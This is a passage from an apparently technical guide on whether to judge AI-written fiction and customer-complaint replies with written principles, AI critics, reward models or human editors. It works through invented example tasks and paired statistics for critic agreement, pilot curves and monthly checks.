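| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| General readers, writing quality | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |

Experts clearly preferred the human passages until the models were fine-tuned, after which they preferred the AI passages modestly on quality and strongly on style. General readers had preferred the AI's writing from the start, so a developer who relied on their judgement would have seen no problem with the prompted models.

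In a second paper on the experiment, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) argue that prose like Marilynne Robinson's depends on choices made sentence by sentence, which nobody can specify in a prompt. The results fit that view but don't establish it. The experiment compared prompting with fine-tuning as ways to convey a style to a model that writes, and it had no constitution, critic or reward model. Even the prompted models saw 20 examples, so the experiment didn't compare principles with examples. Fine-tuning also used 583 times as much text as prompting, on average.

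Some of the improvement may have come from removing chatbot habits. An AI-text detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Among experts, the density of clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of the link between detectability and preference before fine-tuning, and almost none afterwards. Clichés are fairly easy to describe, so a principle against them might have had some of the same effect.

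Fine-tuning was cheap, at a median of $81 per author, which includes generating 100,000 words but not editing or paying the authors. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's books to imitate them shouldn't count as fair use under US law, so a developer would be wise to get permission. The method also teaches a model to resemble existing work, which may not suit magazine editors who want to be surprised.

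Exemplary work can also improve written criteria. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), critics compared expert-written sections of academic papers with versions by GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8. Untrained critics preferred the AI version 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of the time, and critics with AI-written rubrics preferred it every time. After the researchers tuned the rubrics on a set of expert sections, the critics scored the human versions of new papers higher. The method assumes that the expert's version is always better. The trained writers often preferred text from fine-tuned AI to other writers' work, so a developer should have judges confirm this assumption before building it into a rubric.

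### A minimum standard with learned preference above it

Many tasks combine a part that people can write down with a part they can't. Editors can say that an opening mustn't contradict the prompt, exceed the word limit or confuse the characters, even if they can't say why they prefer the stuck key to the bins. A developer can have a critic check the written part and leave the ranking to a reward model:

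reward = s if the output passes every check, and f if it fails any

Here s is the reward model's score and f is a fixed value below any score the reward model is likely to give. Adding the two kinds of score would be riskier, because a model could make up for contradicting the prompt with an especially moving last line. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, models recovered points in much this way when each criterion earned its own reward.

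The editors should compare outputs that have already passed the checks. Otherwise, many of their choices will only train the reward model to penalise contradictions, which the critic can already detect. The checks should also be few and clear, because one false alarm can cause an excellent story to be rejected. The exclusions that Sibley thought people could state fit this requirement.

With this arrangement, people can inspect part of the standard, and the developer can tighten a check without collecting new preferences. The reward model can still learn to give high scores to something the editors dislike, such as repeated descriptions of a dead parent's coat in a hallway. If the editors can name the fault, the developer can add a check for it; otherwise, the editors will need to judge new pairs that include it.

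### Leaving the choice to people

When judges don't share a standard, or when the model has only a few outputs to choose between, a person should usually make the choice. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid their experts $75 for ten comparisons of writing quality. At that rate, collecting three verdicts on each of 2,000 pairs to train a reward model would cost $45,000. The same money would pay a person to make 6,000 choices directly, so a magazine that publishes 50 stories a year doesn't need a reward model.

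People can't score every output that reinforcement learning produces, but they can still make the most important decisions. A critic might reject the weakest outputs and leave an editor to choose from the best five. Or the developer can send the editor only the pairs on which the reward model is unsure, for example those it gives a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The editor should also see a few pairs on which the model is confident, to catch mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed.

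Judges shouldn't learn which outputs came from AI until they have finished judging. Chakrabarty and Dhillon later interviewed 21 of their writers. Many said that finding out they had preferred AI writing made them doubt their own taste, and some began to question what they had meant by good writing. Judges who found out halfway through might apply a different standard to the remaining pairs.

### What a developer loses without principles

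Anyone can read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, but a reward model's standard is stored in billions of parameters, and its developer can describe only how it behaves. *UniCreative* (2026) gives this opacity as a reason to prefer critics that write out criteria for each request. The critic may not have followed those criteria, but people at least have something specific to check. Precedents offer some of this transparency too, because an author who disputes a verdict can read the cases behind it.

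A reward model is also slower to revise than a constitution. If the editors tire of stories that end on an unanswered question, a developer with a constitution can change a line, rerun the held-out pairs and relabel the training data in a day. With a reward model, the editors have to judge enough new pairs to outweigh the old ones.

Without principles, hidden biases in the judges' choices are also harder to catch. Fein and colleagues corrected for length because earlier research had given them reason to suspect it. They also note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and nobody can correct for every way that may affect their votes. If editors consistently favour stories set in cities like their own, a reward model will learn that preference without anyone having approved it. Nobody would write such a preference into a constitution, though a critic may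 have the same bias from its own training.

Developers can recover some of this protection by making small edits to a response and checking whether the reward model's score changes. For example, they can move a story from London to Lagos, change the characters' names, or add a paragraph of padding. This only finds biases that someone thinks to test for, so people with different backgrounds from the judges should help choose the edits.

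### When a partly adequate constitution is still better

A constitution that misses a small part of the standard can still be a better choice than a reward model. When the articulated share is high, meaning that written criteria recover most of the preference signal a trained model can predict, a reward model would improve agreement only slightly. A gain of two points rarely justifies giving up a standard that people can read and change.

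A rough standard may also be good enough for a weak model. In the study by Motwani and colleagues, three professional annotators mostly preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's, and all three agreed on 70.8 per cent of the comparisons. On average, two annotators agreed about 81 per cent of the time, far more than judges usually do on competent stories, so the differences were probably easy to see. Written criteria can produce improvements of that kind even if they would not show which of two good openings is better.

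A constitution is also the better choice when expert judgements are scarce. A developer with only 300 judged pairs is better off using them to test and improve a constitution, because a reward model trained on them may learn little more than to judge by length. A constitution is also better when the standard changes often, since old pairs go out of date, and when the developer has to justify decisions to the people they affect. For example, a school that uses AI feedback on pupils' essays should be able to tell a pupil what the feedback rewards, even if a reward model would agree with the teachers slightly more often.

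## Two tasks taken through every test

Suppose one developer wants a model to write flash fiction (very short stories) for a magazine, and another wants a model to reply to customer complaints. Both tasks and all their results are invented and only illustrate how the tests fit together.

Task A is choosing flash fiction, and the judges are three of the magazine's editors. Real magazines publish some of their standards. The flash fiction magazine SmokeLong Quarterly (2025) asks competition entrants for a solid narrative arc, "line-level art" and a theme that feels necessary. It is more definite about what it rejects, such as racist or homophobic language. Its *General Submissions* page calls the magazine's aesthetic "an ever-changing set of principles" and advises writers to read past issues.

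In Task B, three experienced complaint handlers rank replies to complaints. Research on customer service already provides criteria: whether the company treated the customer with respect, followed a fair process and offered a fair outcome. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), three people scored 200 conversations on these criteria, and their scores had average rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.83. *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) describes a similar design, in which three evaluators compared anonymised replies to hotel reviews.

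Each developer has 400 held-out pairs. Every pair comes from a different prompt, and the same model wrote both outputs. All three judges choose between the two outputs, and the majority verdict is the label.

### Rules to fix in advance

The developers should write down their decision rules before they see any results, because afterwards it is easy to find a reason for the cheaper option. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the same precaution by fixing in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. Both developers adopt this procedure:

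1. If two judges agree on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs, even after discussion, personalise the outputs or leave the choice to people.
2. Compare the real principles with no principles and with irrelevant ones. If the real ones don't help, don't credit the constitution with the critic's accuracy.
3. Compare the constitution with a reward model. If the reward model is better by at least five points, use it to judge quality. If its advantage is clearly smaller than that, keep the constitution. If the result is unclear, collect more pairs.
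4. Run the best-of-n pilot. Start a short training run only if judges increasingly prefer the picks as n grows.
5. Keep comparing the critic with people during and after training.

The 60 per cent in the first rule corresponds to a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.2. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends its test of AI critics only where the kappa between people is at least 0.2.

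### What the judges' agreement allows

The editors are unanimous on 220 pairs and split two to one on 180. The complaint handlers are unanimous on 280 and split on 120. The remaining figures follow from these counts and the formulas for agreement and its ceiling.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two judges | (220 + 180/3) / 400 = 70% | (280 + 120/3) / 400 = 80% |
| Chance that one judge gives the shared verdict, p | (1 + √0.4) / 2 = 0.82 | (1 + √0.6) / 2 = 0.89 |
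| Perfect critic against the majority, 3p² − 2p³ | 91% | 96% |
| A fourth judge against the majority | 0.82 × 0.91 + 0.18 × 0.09 = 76% | 0.89 × 0.96 + 0.11 × 0.04 = 86% |

The last row gives the chance that the fourth judge agrees with the majority, which is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. This is a fairer target than 100 per cent and often more useful than the ceiling. The fourth judge must be a new person, because each of the original three helped form the majority and would match it on 85 per cent of pairs in Task A.

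If the pairs vary in difficulty, the ceilings could be as low as 70 and 80 per cent.

### Why the comparisons have to be paired

Each developer now runs the critic under four conditions and also tests a reward model trained on separate pairs.

| Percentage matching the majority | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| No principles | 61 | 66 |
| Irrelevant principles | 60 | 65 |
| Real principles | 64 | 83 |
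| Twenty judged examples | 68 | 81 |
| Trained reward model | 76 | 84 |

The standard error of a percentage describes how much it would typically vary between samples of this size. For the real principles in Task A it is:

√(0.64 × 0.36 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 points

The 95 per cent margin of error is about twice the standard error, so the true figure plausibly lies between 59 and 69 per cent. The critic without principles has almost the same standard error. If the two results came from different sets of pairs, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.4² + 2.4²), or 3.4 points, and the three-point gain would have a margin of error of nearly seven points.

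But both conditions use the same 400 pairs, and on most of them the critic gives the same verdict with and without the principles. Those pairs reveal nothing about which condition is better. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore recommends taking the difference on each question and calculating the standard error from those differences. When every answer is either right or wrong, this comes to:

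standard error = √(b + w − (b − w)² / n) / n

Here b is the number of pairs that only the first condition gets right, w is the number that only the second gets right, and n is the total. Suppose the principles correct 30 of the critic's verdicts and make 18 correct ones wrong. The standard error is √(48 − 0.36) / 400, or 1.7 points, half the unpaired standard error. The next table gives invented counts for each comparison, with 95 per cent margins.

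| Comparison | Task A: b, w | Task A: difference in points | Task B: b, w | Task B: difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real principles against none | 30, 18 | 3 ± 3.4 | 92, 24 | 17 ± 5.0 |
| Real principles against irrelevant ones | 34, 18 | 4 ± 3.5 | 96, 24 | 18 ± 5.1 |
| Examples against real principles | 46, 30 | 4 ± 4.3 | 20, 28 | −2 ± 3.4 |
| Reward model against real principles | 84, 36 | 12 ± 5.2 | 32, 28 | 1 ± 3.8 |

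The principles clearly help in Task B but might not in Task A. If they made no difference in Task A, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would still occur about 11 times in 100. For the comparison with irrelevant principles, the figure is about 4 in 100, but this is one of four comparisons, and running several makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, can correct for this with Holm's method, which multiplies the smallest of the four probabilities by four, the next by three, and so on. This raises the 4 in 100 to about 11 in 100. The reward model's advantage is still clear after the correction.

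More pairs could settle whether the principles help in Task A. Miller's formula gives the number needed to detect a difference 80 per cent of the time. With right-or-wrong answers it becomes:

n = 7.85 × (share of verdicts that change − difference²) / difference²

To reliably detect a three-point gain when 48 of 400 verdicts change, the developer needs n = 7.85 × (0.12 − 0.0009) / 0.0009, or about 1,040 pairs. With 400, the developer can reliably detect a gain of only about five points. In this case the extra pairs aren't worth buying. The reward model's advantage over the constitution is 6.8 points even at the bottom of its range, so a more precise estimate of what the principles add wouldn't change the decision.

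These margins also depend on the pairs being independent. Taking four pairs from each of 100 prompts would give less information than taking one from each of 400, because a prompt that confuses the critic once will probably do so again. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* used 200 pairs for each critic but only ten prompts, so it calculated its margins by resampling whole prompts. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark.

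### The share that the principles recover

The reward model's score shows roughly how much of the judges' preference a model can predict, and the developers can work out what share of that the principles recover. A critic that guesses scores 50 per cent, so the share recovered is the constitution's rise above 50 divided by the reward model's:

- Task A: (64 − 50) / (76 − 50) = 14/26, or 54 per cent
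- Task B: (83 − 50) / (84 − 50) = 33/34, or 97 per cent

Given sampling error, the plausible range is about 36 to 71 per cent for Task A and about 86 to 108 per cent for Task B. A figure above 100 per cent would mean that the constitution beats the reward model.

Much of each share comes from the critic's existing taste. Without written principles, the critic recovers 11/26 (42 per cent) in Task A and 16/34 (47 per cent) in Task B, so the principles add 12 percentage points in Task A and 50 in Task B.

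A bad reward model can also make a constitution look better than it is. If the reward model in Task A had scored 66 per cent, the share would have been 14/16, or 88 per cent, even though the constitution predicted the editors' choices no better. The developer should therefore look at the fourth-judge figure as well. In Task A the reward model reaches it, at 76 per cent, while the constitution is 12 points below it. In Task B the constitution is three points below it.

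Fiction doesn't always look like Task A. Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria recovered only 57 per cent of the predictable preference in stories rated by crowds, but all of it in lists of the best stories chosen by experts. (They used a ranking score instead of accuracy, so their 57 isn't directly comparable with the 54 here.) A real magazine's editors could have a standard that is easy to write down.

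The pattern in Task A has a precedent, though a qualified one. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested critics on 4,729 judgements of writing quality. GPT-4o matched 40.9 per cent of them unaided and 54.3 per cent with five examples, and more examples didn't help. A reward model trained on about 1,000 AI-written paragraphs, before and after professional writers edited them, reached 74.3 per cent. But many of the test pairs compared human writing with AI writing, and GPT-4o tended to prefer the AI's. On the 300 pairs in which people wrote both texts, the reward model and GPT-4o with examples tied at 67.3 per cent.

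### The pilot

Each developer uses 200 new prompts, and for each prompt their judges compare the critic's pick with a random output. The developer in Task A also tests the reward model. All these results have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

| Percentage of wins for the pick from | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A, constitution | 50 | 58 | 60 | 57 |
| Task A, reward model | 51 | 61 | 67 | 71 |
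| Task B, constitution | 49 | 66 | 74 | 78 |

The benefit of the constitution for fiction levels off almost at once, so it probably does little more than help the critic avoid weak stories. Fein and colleagues found something similar. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best untrained critic on existing stories, did no better than chance at predicting which of two new AI stories people would prefer.

The other two curves keep rising, which is a good reason to try a short training run.

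### Task A: editors keep the final choice

The critic uses the written principles only to reject stories that fall below the magazine's minimum standards, such as a ban on racist language. The 64 per cent result on the held-out pairs doesn't show whether the critic can do this, because those pairs tested something else. A separate test on 200 stories that the editors consider acceptable would show how often the critic rejects acceptable work. If it rejects none of them, its true rate of wrongful rejection is probably below 1.5 per cent.

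A reward model trained on the editors' choices then ranks the stories that pass and provides the reward for training. For publication, an editor chooses from the five highest-scoring stories. The editor is needed most at this stage because the best stories tend to have similar scores. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55 per cent of the time when the scores were within half a point on a ten-point scale, compared with 80 per cent when the gap was more than three points.

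Twenty judged examples would be a cheaper substitute for the reward model. They bring the critic to 68 per cent, eight points below the reward model. That might be enough for a magazine that can't afford thousands of expert judgements.

### Task B: a constitution with regular checks

In Task B, the principles help, the reward model's advantage is at most 4.8 points, and the pilot curve rises. The developer therefore trains on feedback based on the constitution and can update it whenever the refund policy changes.

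Every month, the three judges compare 100 new pairs from the current model, and the developer counts how often the critic agrees with their majority. With so few pairs, this check can only detect large changes. If the critic's accuracy is still 83 per cent, it will match the majority on 75 pairs or fewer in only about 3 per cent of checks, so it is sensible to investigate at 75 or below. If its accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent, about nine in ten checks will detect the drop. A slow decline of three or four points would go unnoticed for months unless the developer pools the results over time.

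The judges should also keep comparing successive versions of the model, because a critic can still pick the better reply in each pair while all the replies get worse.

### Changing one number

If the real principles in Task A had scored 75 per cent instead of 64, the share recovered would be 25/26, or 96 per cent, and the reward model would be only one point ahead. If the verdicts also differed on as many pairs as they do in Task B, that advantage would again be at most 4.8 points. The constitution would then be the better choice for judging quality as well as minimum standards. The developer would still need to repeat the pilot, because the old curve came from weaker principles. Editors could still make the final choice.

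Suppose the pick from 64 in Task B had won only 52 per cent of comparisons instead of 78. The constitution would still match the majority on 83 per cent of the held-out pairs. But the curve would rise to 74 per cent and then fall by 22 points, far more than sampling error would explain, so the developer shouldn't train on this constitution yet.

The developer might find that the replies the critic picked from 64 offer every customer an apology, a refund, a voucher and a call from the manager. The principles reward a generous remedy, and ordinary replies were never generous enough to reveal the problem. The complaint handlers could add a principle that the remedy should be in proportion to the fault, and the developer could run the pilot again. In the meantime, the critic could still choose the best of 16 replies, without any training, since judges liked those picks.

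### Thresholds that are matters of judgement

The thresholds are judgements that the arithmetic can't settle. The five-point rule depends on whether better agreement is worth the cost of expert labels and the loss of a readable standard. Expert verdicts on 3,000 training pairs, one per pair, would cost $22,500 at $7.50 each, the rate in the study that compared AI models with trained writers. A developer who already had those verdicts might accept a gain of two points. With a two-point rule, the result for Task B would be unclear, because the reward model's advantage could be anywhere from −2.8 to 4.8 points.

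The 60 per cent minimum for agreement, the 95 per cent confidence level and the alarm at 75 matches are also choices. Treating the majority as correct is another, and it matters more in Task A, where one editor disagrees with the other two on 45 per cent of pairs.

Formal tests contain similar choices. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) leave out one judge at a time and test whether the critic represents the remaining judges as well as that person does. Because AI labels are cheaper, they give the critic an allowance, and suggest 0.2 when it replaces experts and 0.1 when it replaces crowdworkers. The models they examined passed on almost every dataset with an allowance above 0.3 and failed on almost all of them below 0.05. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more, but a magazine that values its editors' taste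 might reasonably want a stricter test for a critic that replaces them.

Omar and colleagues instead replace one human verdict on each item with the critic's, and by default allow disagreement within the panel to rise by no more than a tenth. In their experiments, critics passed in 71 of 201 cases, or 95 when each used its best prompt. In Task B, a critic that matches the majority on 83 per cent of pairs would disagree with any one judge on about 22.5 per cent, while two judges disagree with each other on 20 per cent. Replacing one of the three judges would raise average disagreement to (20 + 22.5 + 22.5) / 3, or 21.7 per cent, an increase of about 8 per cent. This increase is within the limit, but its margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the critic wouldn't pass with confidence. The developer can still use the critic to train a model, as long as the complaint handlers keep doing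 the monthly checks.
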